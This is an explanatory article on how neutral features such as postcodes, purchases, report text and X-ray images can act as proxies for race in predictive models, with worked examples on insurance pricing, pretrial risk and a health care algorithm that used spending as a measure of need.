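# Proxies for race and other protected attributes in machine learning, and whether their effects are unfair or compensating

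## What does it mean for a neutral feature to stand in for race?

Banks, insurers, employers and parole boards use statistical models to predict what people will do, and many countries legally restrict how they may use a person's race or sex in their decisions. The usual precaution is to leave race and sex out of the model. But a person's postal code, surname or taste in music can reveal much of the same information. Information that stands in for race in this way is called a proxy, and a model that relies on one can treat people differently by race even though race is not one of its inputs.

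*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical company that sets car insurance prices by predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars, but the company cannot observe aggressiveness. Members of one racial group are also more likely than other people to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. If the company charges extra for red cars, members of this group will on average pay more than others.

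In the invented example, the colour of a car does help to predict accidents. But colour reflects both temperament and race, and an insurer that looks only at colour cannot separate the two, so leaving race out makes its prices unfair. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a simple version of the case, the insurer could separate them if it also recorded race. It could then discount the part of the preference for red that is associated with race, and its prices would no longer depend on race.

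(Real insurers do not price on paint. Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, a US trade group, told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that colour is not a factor in the price of car insurance. The insurer State Farm points out that the identification number it uses to assess a vehicle contains nothing about colour.)

### How a model learns from past records

A model here is a rule that takes facts about a person, called features, and predicts an outcome. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a parole board that wants to release prisoners who will not reoffend. An actuary working for the board gathers records of people it released in the past. Each record includes features such as age, sex and education, and shows whether a court convicted the person again within five years. A learning algorithm finds patterns that connect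 the features with reconviction, and these patterns become the model. The board can then enter the features of a prisoner who is up for parole and get a prediction. The features have to be facts the board can know on the day it decides. It needs a prediction because it won't know the outcome until five years later.

No programmer has to write the resulting rule. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson describes a method simple enough to do by hand. Someone plots skis and snowboards on a chart by length and width, and labels each point as one or the other. To classify an unknown object, they measure it, add it to the chart and look at its five nearest neighbours. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, they call the new object a snowboard. The method relies entirely on past examples, so nobody has to define a snowboard.

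Johnson then replaces the objects with people and has the program predict from a person's age whether they are good with computers. If most of the older people in the records are labelled "bad with computers", the program will give the next older person the same label. The records might show this pattern because someone collected them badly, say in a library on the afternoon when teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media, or because the person labelling them was prejudiced. But if the pattern holds in society at large, perhaps because of past discrimination, accurate records will show it too, and better data collection would not help.

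Age, like race, is often a protected attribute, meaning that law or morality restricts its use in decisions about people. The main US statute on employment discrimination covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes cover traits such as disability.

### Blindness, and why people expected it to work

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination, and both matter for proxies. Disparate treatment (direct discrimination in Europe) means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and it requires strong justification. Disparate impact (indirect discrimination in Europe) occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. It requires no intent to discriminate, and such a rule is easier to justify than open disparate treatment.

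Blindness means leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs. Computer scientists also call it fairness through unawareness. On this view, an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use that attribute. The approach is a direct response to the ban on disparate treatment.

People had decent reasons to expect that withholding race and sex from a model would prevent discrimination. The familiar cases were employers who refused to hire women and landlords who turned away Black tenants, and someone who never learns an applicant's race or sex cannot reject them for it. Courts have sometimes said that race and sex are irrelevant to whether a person will do a job well or repay a loan. If so, leaving them out does not make a model less accurate. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) reports that advocates of data mining went further and argued that it removes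 human bias from decisions. The omission is also easy to check, since an auditor only has to read the list of inputs.

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, observes that race and sex do help to predict many of the things that banks and employers want to know, even though the law forbids their use. An algorithm trained without a race column will therefore use other columns that hold much of the same predictive information. If a regulator bans the use of ZIP codes (US postal codes) and attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, training will turn up other features that track race and sex, perhaps slightly less well. If the regulator bans those too, training will turn up more. Hellman adds that the system has no motives, and so no wish to discriminate. Training selects these features because they help with prediction.

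In the red car case, race does not predict accidents, so the courts are right that it is irrelevant, but ignoring race still leads to unfair prices.

Features can also reveal race in combination, even when none does so alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of names on a résumé, which can reveal gender on their own, and browsing history, where many small items can reveal it together. The second kind of proxy is much harder to spot by reading a list of inputs, since each item may look harmless.

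Blindness can still be useful, and adding the protected attribute can make matters worse. Kusner and colleagues also used survey records of 21,790 US law students to predict their first-year grades, once with race and sex among the features and once without. They then used a causal model to estimate what each student's record would have looked like had the student been of another race. Both models' predictions changed, but the blind model's changed less. The blind model was also a little less accurate, with a typical error of 0.894 against 0.873. The result differs from the red car case because they assumed that race, through social disadvantage, affects the grades themselves as well as the features. Whether blindness helps depends on how race is related to the rest of the data, which can't be determined from the list of inputs.

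Lenders still begin by leaving protected attributes out of their models. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), a practitioner at the lending company Upstart, describes how institutions then search the remaining features for proxies, using a mixture of judgement and improvised statistics, and usually delete the ones they find. Deleting them makes the model's predictions less accurate.

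### From redlining to redundant encoding

Discrimination by proxy is much older than machine learning. In redlining, banks and other firms denied or limited services in particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of colour. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) describes redlining as a historic form of discrimination that uses a person's neighbourhood as a proxy for their race. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole titled their 1997 law article in *Constitutional Commentary* *Discrimination by Proxy*.

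Computer scientists describe this problem in terms of redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting a protected attribute from other features. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) traces the idea to a 2008 paper. The encodings are redundant because the data contain the same information twice, so deleting the protected attribute leaves the information in the other features.

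Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used the idea to argue against blindness. One motivating case, from a newspaper report, was a tracking network that recorded where web users lived, what they read and how they shopped, and sorted them into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", was made up of younger families with a median household income a little over $50,000. A credit card company used the groups to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The worry was that it might steer members of minorities towards worse offers without asking about race. Dwork and colleagues argued that deleting the sensitive field achieves little when months or years of such activity are on file. Removing the "sex" and "interested in" entries from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, because his friends' profiles point to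 it. They classed redlining as a well-known form of the same problem, and added that a redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody has noticed it.

Algorithms can now find proxies for race without anyone intending it, whereas a bank that drew a line around a Black neighbourhood generally knew why it was doing so. A White House report on big data warned that companies might "digitally redline" unwanted groups. A company could do this on purpose, by rejecting applicants by postal code to hide that it was rejecting them by ethnicity. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls this masking, but judges that accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), two American law professors, likewise describe a shift from proxies chosen by people to proxies found by algorithms.

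Barocas and Selbst brought redundant encodings to a wide legal readership. They also argued to the US regulator of employment discrimination that data-driven decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it. They define a redundant encoding as a case where other data happen to reveal who belongs to a protected class. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes this definition and illustrates it with a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan records. The records contain nothing about skin colour, but the system predicts default from postcodes, which look neutral and may correlate with skin colour.

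Proxies are hard to deal with because the criteria that reveal group membership are often the same ones a sensible decision-maker would want to use. A postcode may indicate both a borrower's race and their income, which affects whether they can repay, so removing the postcode removes information about both. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, concedes that there is no obvious way to determine how closely a relevant feature must correlate with a protected attribute before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

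### Proxy features and proxy labels

In machine learning, "proxy" can also mean a measured label (the recorded value of an outcome) that stands in for what someone actually wants to predict, and the two senses are easy to confuse. The parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its records cannot show this, since some offenders are never caught and courts sometimes convict the innocent. The actuary therefore uses reconviction as a proxy for reoffending. Tschantz grants that this kind of proxy raises fairness concerns of its own and sets it aside.

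In a well-known example of a proxy label, a widely used American health care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending on a patient as a measure of how much care the patient needed, as Swisher recounts in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*. This section is instead about proxy features, such as a postcode or a purchase, which stand in for race.

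A model can have both a proxy feature and a proxy label. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime by neighbourhood from arrest records. Neighbourhood is a proxy feature for race because of a history of segregated housing. Arrests are a proxy label for crime, and they run higher wherever the city sends more police. Deleting neighbourhood from the inputs would not make arrest records a better measure of who breaks the law. In the red car case, the insurer wants to predict accidents and has records of them, so the label is sound, but the proxy feature still causes trouble.

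Even when applied only to features, "proxy" has two senses. Tschantz compares the sentence "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" with the sentence "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes proxy capacity, which is how well ZIP codes predict race, and the second describes proxy use, which is what a particular model does with them. A feature can have high proxy capacity and do no harm in a model that doesn't use it. Writers disagree about what a feature needs, beyond capacity and use, to count as a proxy.

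### Direction and fairness

The proxy effect is any part of a feature's weight in a model that comes from the feature's link with race. Nearly all the examples so far harm a disadvantaged group, but the effect can also favor one. Suppose the racial group in the red car example drove red cars less often than other people, and everything else stayed the same. The insurer would still charge extra for red cars, so members of the group would pay less on average than their accident record warrants, and everyone else would pay more than theirs warrants.

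Since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against the use of race in admissions, universities have had to ask whether they may favour applicants whose parents did not go to college if part of their reason is that this is likely to help minority applicants. Hellman asks whether being the first in one's family to attend college is then a proxy for race, and what would follow if it were.

A proxy effect is adverse if it worsens the disadvantaged group's results and favourable if it improves them. These terms describe only the direction of the effect. Anyone who calls a favourable effect "compensating" also claims that it offsets a disadvantage the group suffers in the data or in society, and needs to support that claim with an argument.

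The direction of a given proxy effect is therefore a separate question from its fairness. The direction is a matter of fact that can be determined with suitable data. But two people could agree on every price the insurer charges and still disagree about whether the effect is fair to the group and to the people outside it.

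## How much do purchases, tastes and other ordinary data reveal about race?

Americans' purchases together reveal a good deal about their race, although hardly any single purchase does. The longest series of figures comes from *Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020), which used a market research survey that asked thousands of US adults every year from 1992 to 2016 which products and brands they bought, used or owned. Each year's answers yielded between 7,241 and 9,368 variables.

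To predict race, they took a sample of 4,150 people for each year, half of them white and half not, so random guessing would be right half the time. They trained three standard algorithms on 70% of the sample and tested a weighted combination of them on the remaining 30%. Its predictions were correct about 79% of the time for 1992 and about 87% for 2016.

The most revealing single product in 2016 was a battery flashlight, which white people were more likely to own. Knowing only whether someone owned one was enough to guess their race correctly 64% of the time. In 1992 the most revealing product was a pet, at 63%. Some items on the lists, such as washing machines and air conditioners, may simply reflect the income gap between white and non-white households. But the lists also include baking chips and sticky tape, which almost anyone can afford.

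Bertrand and Kamenica also tried to predict race from magazine reading, social attitudes and babies' names. In 2002, knowing whether someone read *Ebony*, a magazine for Black readers, was enough to guess their race correctly 72% of the time. Answers to 83 questions in a national survey of social attitudes predicted race correctly 80% of the time in 1976 and 75% in 2016, though the data covered only 228 people a year. A baby's first name was less informative, and among Californian births in 2016 it correctly predicted whether the mother was white about 65% of the time for boys and 63% for girls.

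### Amazon orders and Facebook Likes

Berke, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, tried something similar with records of actual purchases. Their data came from *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Calacci and colleagues, 2024), for which 5,027 US customers shared their orders from 2018 to 2022 and answered a survey about themselves. The later study used only the 4,248 customers who had bought at least 50 different products. About 84% of them were white, 9% Asian and 8% Black, and some reported more than one race.

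For each of 1,619 product categories, the model received only a yes or no for whether the customer had ever bought something in it, with nothing about quantity or brand. The researchers trained it on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest.

Berke and colleagues measured the model's success by AUC, short for "area under the curve", which most of the studies below also use. For Black customers, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Black customer a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen customer who is not Black. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC was 0.81 for Black customers, 0.79 for white customers and 0.76 for Asian customers.

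The information was spread thinly across many categories. Hair extensions were the strongest sign that a customer was Black, multiplying the odds by about nine, while pickles and trampolines pointed towards a white customer. By comparison, buying rolling papers multiplied the odds that someone in the household used marijuana by 34. Some of the odder entries on the race lists, such as exercise step platforms, may be flukes, because the data included only 354 Black customers. With a random 1% of the categories, the AUC for Black customers was 0.56. It rose to 0.67 with a tenth and 0.76 with half, and was still rising when all the categories were included. Berke and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because Amazon has far more customers and far more detail on each.

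Their study follows a well-known 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski and two colleagues predicted personal traits from the Facebook Likes of 58,000 users. Likes predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93 and smoking with an AUC of 0.73. Amazon purchases predicted both about as well, with AUCs of roughly 0.9 and 0.73.

These results make it harder to decide which features to worry about. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, cites legal scholarship which holds that online purchases, location data or membership of a digital group may track race more closely than postal codes, income or criminal records, the proxies people usually name.

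### What a police report gives away

Written text can reveal race even after the obvious clues are removed. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with any mention of race, ethnicity, names and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built software to remove these details and tested how much the remaining text revealed about race.

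They used 1,445 reports from 36 states, each with a single arrested person. Police had recorded 54.7% of these people as white, 36.1% as Black and 9.2% as belonging to other groups. A language model, Grok 4.3, scored each report on a long list of possible clues, including neighbourhood, clothing, cars, pets, religious practice and manner of speech. A simple statistical model then combined the scores to predict whether the arrested person was non-white.

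The AUC was 0.82 with every clue available, including outright statements of the person's race in some reports. It fell to 0.70 when the researchers removed the scores for everything the law covers. Much of the remaining information about race came from location. The AUC fell to 0.63 when they also removed addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses and landmarks, along with hairstyle and eye colour. A prosecutor who knew little beyond the county and the alleged offence would score about 0.53.

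Walia and colleagues would not remove every hint of race. For example, they think a prosecutor should read a victim's words in African American Vernacular English as spoken, because they may matter to the case. They also caution that a language model is only a stand-in for a human reader. It may pick up cues that a person would miss, and it lacks the experience of a senior prosecutor who has read reports from the same county for years.

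### Race in an X-ray

In all these cases, a person can look at the list of clues and see why some of them work. The clues in medical images are less obvious. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that standard image-recognition models can tell a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves.

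Researchers trained models to predict race from chest X-rays, using three large collections that covered about 209,000 patients. They checked the predictions against each patient's recorded race, which they treated as self-reported. The share of Black patients ranged from 4.8% to 46.8% across the collections. The models had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and at least 0.91 on patients from a different one. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

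The researchers then tried to find out how the models identified race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together with about 0.65. Black patients tend to have denser bones, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, but the AUC for Black patients stayed around 0.95. In most cases, the models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also performed well on some images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays.

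A model's AUC fell sharply, to 0.75, when Gichoya and colleagues trained it on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases. Disease may therefore account for more of the result than their other tests suggest, although they conclude that they could not identify any feature that explains it.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study of heart ultrasound, reports that models could predict age and sex accurately from the videos, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The experiments suggest that the models predicted race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients. This may not be true of X-rays, where predictions of race were much stronger and did carry over. Nobody has yet shown what the X-ray models rely on.

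### How weak signals add up

Pickles and flashlights are informative in combination because each shifts the odds a little and the shifts multiply. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. As Sharma states the rule, the odds that a person belongs to a group, given some evidence, are the odds for a random person multiplied by how many times more common the evidence is inside the group than outside it.

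Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population. The starting odds are 0.13 / 0.87, or 0.149. Now suppose there are ten product preferences, each 1.5 times as common in the group as among everyone else, and a customer turns out to have all ten. If the preferences are independent, the odds become

0.149 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 8.6

which is a probability of about 90%.

| Preferences the customer is known to have | Odds of membership | Probability |
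|---|---|---|
| None known | 0.149 | 13% |
| One | 0.22 | 18% |
| Five | 1.1 | 53% |
| Ten | 8.6 | 90% |

The example makes prediction look easier than it would be with real data, for two reasons. The first is that few people have all ten preferences. If 60% of the group and 40% of everyone else have each one, only about six group members in a thousand have all ten. A more typical member has six and lacks four, and each missing preference multiplies the odds of belonging to the group by two thirds. That person's odds come to 0.34, a probability of 25%.

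The other is that real preferences are correlated. The calculation assumes that, within the group and outside it, knowing one of a person's preferences doesn't help predict the others. But someone who buys a tent is likely to buy a sleeping bag and a camping stove as well, and all three purchases mostly show that the person goes camping. If the ten preferences were five pairs, and the two in each pair always occurred together, having all ten would be worth only five separate pieces of evidence, and the probability would be 53%. If all ten came from a single habit, it would be 18%.

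If 52% of one group and 48% of another said yes to each of 9,000 independent questions, the answers together would sort more than 99.9% of people correctly. The survey Bertrand and Kamenica used had about that many questions, many of them far more revealing, but its answers sorted only 87% of people correctly. Overlap between the answers must explain much of the gap, though 4,150 people are also too few for a model to learn thousands of small weights accurately.

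Some features add less information in combination because they overlap, but others are more informative together. Tschantz gives the example of the language someone speaks at home. It is a poor guide to whether they are an immigrant on its own, since every language is native to somewhere, but a much better one when combined with the country they live in.

### Right about most people, wrong about many

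When a model classifies 87% of people correctly, half of those it labels as members of a group can still be nonmembers. Suppose 130 of 1,000 people belong to the group, and the model is right about 87% of members and 87% of nonmembers. It correctly labels about 113 members, but it also mislabels 13% of the 870 nonmembers, about another 113 people, as members.

A rule that classified everyone as outside the group would also be correct for 87% of these people, but it would identify no members. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate, the share of people who belong to the group. In the Amazon data, a program that classified everyone as white would have been right about 84% of the time. Bertrand and Kamenica avoided the problem by making their samples half white and half non-white, which makes the years easy to compare but doesn't show how often the method would go wrong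 in the actual population.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so that kind of guessing doesn't raise it. An AUC of 0.81 means that the model puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. It doesn't measure how many people a company would misjudge once it chose a cut-off.

The smaller the group, the more evidence it takes to be confident that any one person belongs to it. Sharma calculates that to be 95% sure someone belongs to a group that makes up half the population, the evidence has to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. For a group that makes up 3%, it has to be about 614 times as common. In the earlier example, this would take eight independent preferences for the larger group and sixteen for the smaller one.

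Data that predict race only modestly well on average can still predict it almost perfectly for a few people. Sharma imagines a feature that some members of a group have and nobody else does. It reveals nothing about most members, so its overall correlation with the group may be low, but anyone who has it is certainly a member. The police reports were similarly uneven. Before any redaction, the statistical model put the chance that the arrested person was non-white above 90% or below 10% in 532 of the 1,445 reports, and between 10% and 90% in the rest.

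### A clue in one city and not in the next

How well a feature predicts race depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in the state of Georgia and strongly correlated in Georgia's largest city, Atlanta. Suppose a company uses this feature in hiring software that it sells worldwide, but most of the software's users turn out to be in Atlanta. Is the feature a proxy for race? Tschantz thinks we might have to define proxies relative to particular populations, and then decide which populations matter.

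Suppose, for example, that most Black residents of one city live north of the river, while in another city of the same size most live south of it. Within either city, the side of the river someone lives on strongly predicts their race. In a dataset that combines the two cities without recording which one each person lives in, that link can disappear.

Pooling data from different places can also make race look easier to predict than it is. Walia and colleagues point out that someone would guess race differently for a report from Mississippi than for one from Idaho, based on location alone. Location doesn't help a county prosecutor tell local cases apart, so the researchers calculated the AUC separately within each county and averaged the results.

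Some clues to race remain more reliable than others in new settings. A model that Gichoya and colleagues trained on one collection of chest X-rays identified Black patients equally well in that collection and at Emory University's hospitals, with an AUC of 0.98 in both. For Asian patients, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.91 at Emory. Clues can also become less reliable over time. Guesses based on *Ebony* were right 72% of the time in 2002 and 64% of the time in 2011.

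An auditor who tests on national data can therefore miss a proxy that works well in the city where a lender does most of its business, or flag a feature that reveals nothing about the race of the lender's own customers. Tschantz adds that the sample used to train a model may differ from the sample used to check it, so two honest analysts can disagree about whether a proxy exists.

### Being able to predict race is not the same as using it

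In all of these studies, researchers trained models to predict race, so the results show how well the data can serve as a proxy for race. They don't show whether a lender's model, which is trained to predict default, uses the data as one.

Gichoya and colleagues write that medical models appear to use this ability to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments don't show this. Earlier studies had found that some diagnostic models perform worse for some groups, and this one found that models can identify race from medical images. A connection is plausible, but they did not test for one, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities. Berke and colleagues are more careful about Amazon. They suggest that race may influence systems that choose which adverts to show, because those systems receive similar data, but they say they have no evidence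 that Amazon uses purchases to target its medical services.

Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires examining the model that makes the decision, for example by changing the feature while holding every other input fixed. If changing a customer's purchases never changes a lender's score, the lender's model is not using purchases.

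## How does training create a proxy that nobody intended?

If one racial group has higher costs than another and is also more likely to drive red cars, knowing the colour of someone's car helps predict their costs. A training algorithm will therefore use colour, even if colour has nothing to do with driving.

A model that leaves out a relevant variable gives the wrong weight to whatever is correlated with it, which statisticians call omitted variable bias. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applies this idea to models that leave out race.

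### The weight a feature picks up

Suppose the outcome Y, such as what a customer's accidents cost an insurer, follows the equation

Y = a + βP + γA + error

Here P is 1 for people who have some feature, such as a red car, and 0 for everyone else. A is 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else. The weight β is the difference the feature makes among people of the same group, and γ is the difference between the groups among people with the same value of P. The error averages zero for every combination of P and A.

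A model without A can only compare people who have the feature with people who don't. Let s₁ be the share of group members among people with the feature, and s₀ their share among people without it. The average outcomes are

with the feature: a + β + γs₁

without the feature: a + γs₀

and the difference between them, which is the weight the model learns, is

β + γ(s₁ − s₀) = β + γδ

where δ is the difference between the two shares. The extra term, γδ, is the proxy effect. It is zero if people with the same feature have the same expected outcome in both groups (γ = 0), or if the feature is equally common in both groups (δ = 0). Collecting more data won't shrink it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of β + γδ.

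### Red cars in numbers

In Kusner and colleagues' example, the two groups had equally good accident records, and a hidden trait, aggressiveness, linked red cars to accidents. A version without the hidden trait makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers from each of two groups, A and B. Group A's customers cost it 160 a year on average and group B's cost it 100, perhaps because more of group A live beside busy roads. Car colour makes no difference to cost within either group, so β is 0 and γ is 60. But 60% of group A drive red cars, compared with 20% of group B.

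Of the 800 people with red cars, 600 (75%) belong to group A, compared with 400 (33.3%) of the other 1,200 people. So δ is 0.417, and the learned surcharge for a red car is 60 × 0.417 = 25. Red car owners pay 145 and everyone else pays 120.

An algorithm can learn to use car color as a proxy without any information about the groups. Suppose it starts by charging everyone the overall average of 130. In the records, red car owners cost an average of 15 more than that and other people cost 10 less, so it changes their prices to 145 and 120. The new prices are right on average for both sets of customers, and they reduce the average squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions miss, from 900 to 750, ignoring chance differences between customers of the same group.

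| Customers | Number | Expected cost | Price | Price minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, red car | 600 | 160 | 145 | −15 |
| Group A, other car | 400 | 160 | 120 | −40 |
| Group B, red car | 200 | 100 | 145 | +45 |
| Group B, other car | 800 | 100 | 120 | +20 |

Group A now pays 135 on average and group B pays 125. If the insurer did not record colour, both would pay 130, so the proxy effect is adverse for group A as a whole. But the 400 people in group A who drive other colours pay 10 less than they would without the surcharge, while the 200 red car owners in group B pay 15 more. Those 200 are the most overcharged, because the insurer prices them as if they were probably members of group A.

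Everyone in group A still pays less than their expected cost, and everyone in group B pays more. "Adverse" here means only that using colour raises group A's average price. If the insurer used race openly, it would charge 160 and 100, a gap of 60, and colour brings back a sixth of that gap. (If red cars were more common in group B, δ would be negative and red car owners would get a discount.)

Colour is an unusually simple case because it is useful only as a stand-in for the group. Many features also carry information of their own. Yang and Dobbie invent 50 Black and 50 white defendants awaiting trial. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the white defendants have a criminal record. In a model that includes race, a record raises the predicted chance of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points, and being Black raises it by 33. In a model without race, a record raises it by 70.7 points.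 About 73% of the defendants with a record are Black, against 22% of those without one, so δ is about 0.505. The formula therefore predicts that leaving out race adds 0.505 × 33, or about 16.7 points, to the effect of a record.

Criminal history deserves some weight in this example, but the model without race gives it too much. It predicts an average risk of 67% for Black defendants and 32% for white defendants. With the 54.1-point weight and no direct use of race, the averages would be 64% and 37%. Purging methods try to recover the 54.1-point weight instead of deleting criminal history.

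Models of this kind were standard in American criminal justice when Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight widely used tools for policing, pretrial decisions, sentencing and parole. None used race, and five made no explicit attempt to exclude likely proxies for it.

### Why the groups differ in the data

The size of γ depends on the records, and training treats a difference between groups the same way whatever caused it. Often the difference has a real cause that nobody recorded. When Virginia built a tool in the 1990s to identify low-risk offenders, its sentencing commission found that race was highly predictive of reoffending. As Yang and Dobbie recount, the commission left race out because it judged that race was "standing in" for things that are hard or impossible to measure, including economic deprivation, poor schools, family instability and a lack of jobs. It accepted that omitting race would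 make the tool somewhat less accurate.

That is a plausible account of γ, but poverty affects people's lives whether or not the model includes race. The Virginia tool kept marital status and employment as features, and in a model without race, such features can take on part of the weight that race would have had.

Recording the missing cause can help more than deleting features. Suppose busy roads explain the whole difference in cost between groups A and B. If the insurer records who lives beside one, γ falls to zero and so does the surcharge for red cars, even though group A still drives more of them. But removing the proxy effect doesn't remove group A's disadvantage. Its average price would rise to 160, because the insurer would now be charging for the roads.

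Sometimes the missing cause is other people's discrimination. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, suggest that Black drivers could cost an insurer more because other drivers are more likely to sue them. The insurer would pay those claims, so a model that predicted them would be accurate. They also discuss a hypothetical case from Prince and Schwarcz, in which people who visit a free website about a genetic mutation later make larger health insurance claims, presumably because many of them have the mutation. Here the missing cause is the protected attribute itself, so recording more about people's habits would only give the model more ways to predict who has it.

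A difference can also come from uneven sampling. Suppose groups A and B cost the same to insure, but the insurer found most of its past customers from group A through a broker who served taxi drivers. Taxi drivers drive all day and have more accidents. The records would show a gap of 60 between the groups that doesn't exist among ordinary drivers, and the insurer would charge ordinary drivers extra for red cars because of that gap.

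Uneven measurement of a feature works differently. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing. If police arrest members of one group more readily, its members will have offended less than other people with the same number of arrests. If the groups are otherwise alike, γ is negative, and a model that included race could lower the group's scores to correct for the policing. A model without race can only reduce the weight on arrests a little for everybody, which leaves the group's scores too high. So γδ doesn't capture every way a feature can harm a group, and in this case it slightly reduces the harm that comes from the arrest records.

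### Biased labels: health spending as a measure of need

A group difference can also arise because the recorded label is a worse measure for one group than for another. The best-documented case is the American health care algorithm that used spending as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, predictions and the outcome it was trained on. The paper didn't name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

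Hospitals used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the share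 of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs well, as its makers intended. Among patients with a median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. This gap is easy to miss because Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540, but they also had more active illnesses, 1.90 against 1.20.

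Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or take time away from work and children. They also think Black patients get less care because of problems in their dealings with the health system, which could be poor communication, mistrust or bias. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

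The algorithm's inputs excluded race but included the previous year's diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, so a patient who had received little care could get a low score directly from that history. Features that are more common among Black patients than among equally ill white patients could lower scores further through the proxy effect. The study traces the bias to the label and doesn't separate these two ways of lowering scores, so it is better evidence of the effect a biased label can have than of how much proxies for race contributed.

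The researchers then trained three new models without race as an input, and the models differed only in the label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
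| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital could reasonably defend any of these labels, yet using the last instead of the first nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Doctors' judgement about whom to enrol made much less difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

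After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that fixing a biased label requires understanding health care well enough to find a better one, not a special technique for separating features from race.

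Optum was working with the researchers on a fix but disputed their conclusions. According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. Government Technology reported that two New York regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

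The federal government then published a rule in May 2024 with a section on discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The rule applies to AI and clinical algorithms, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. A court vacated some of the rule's provisions in October 2025. The others remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

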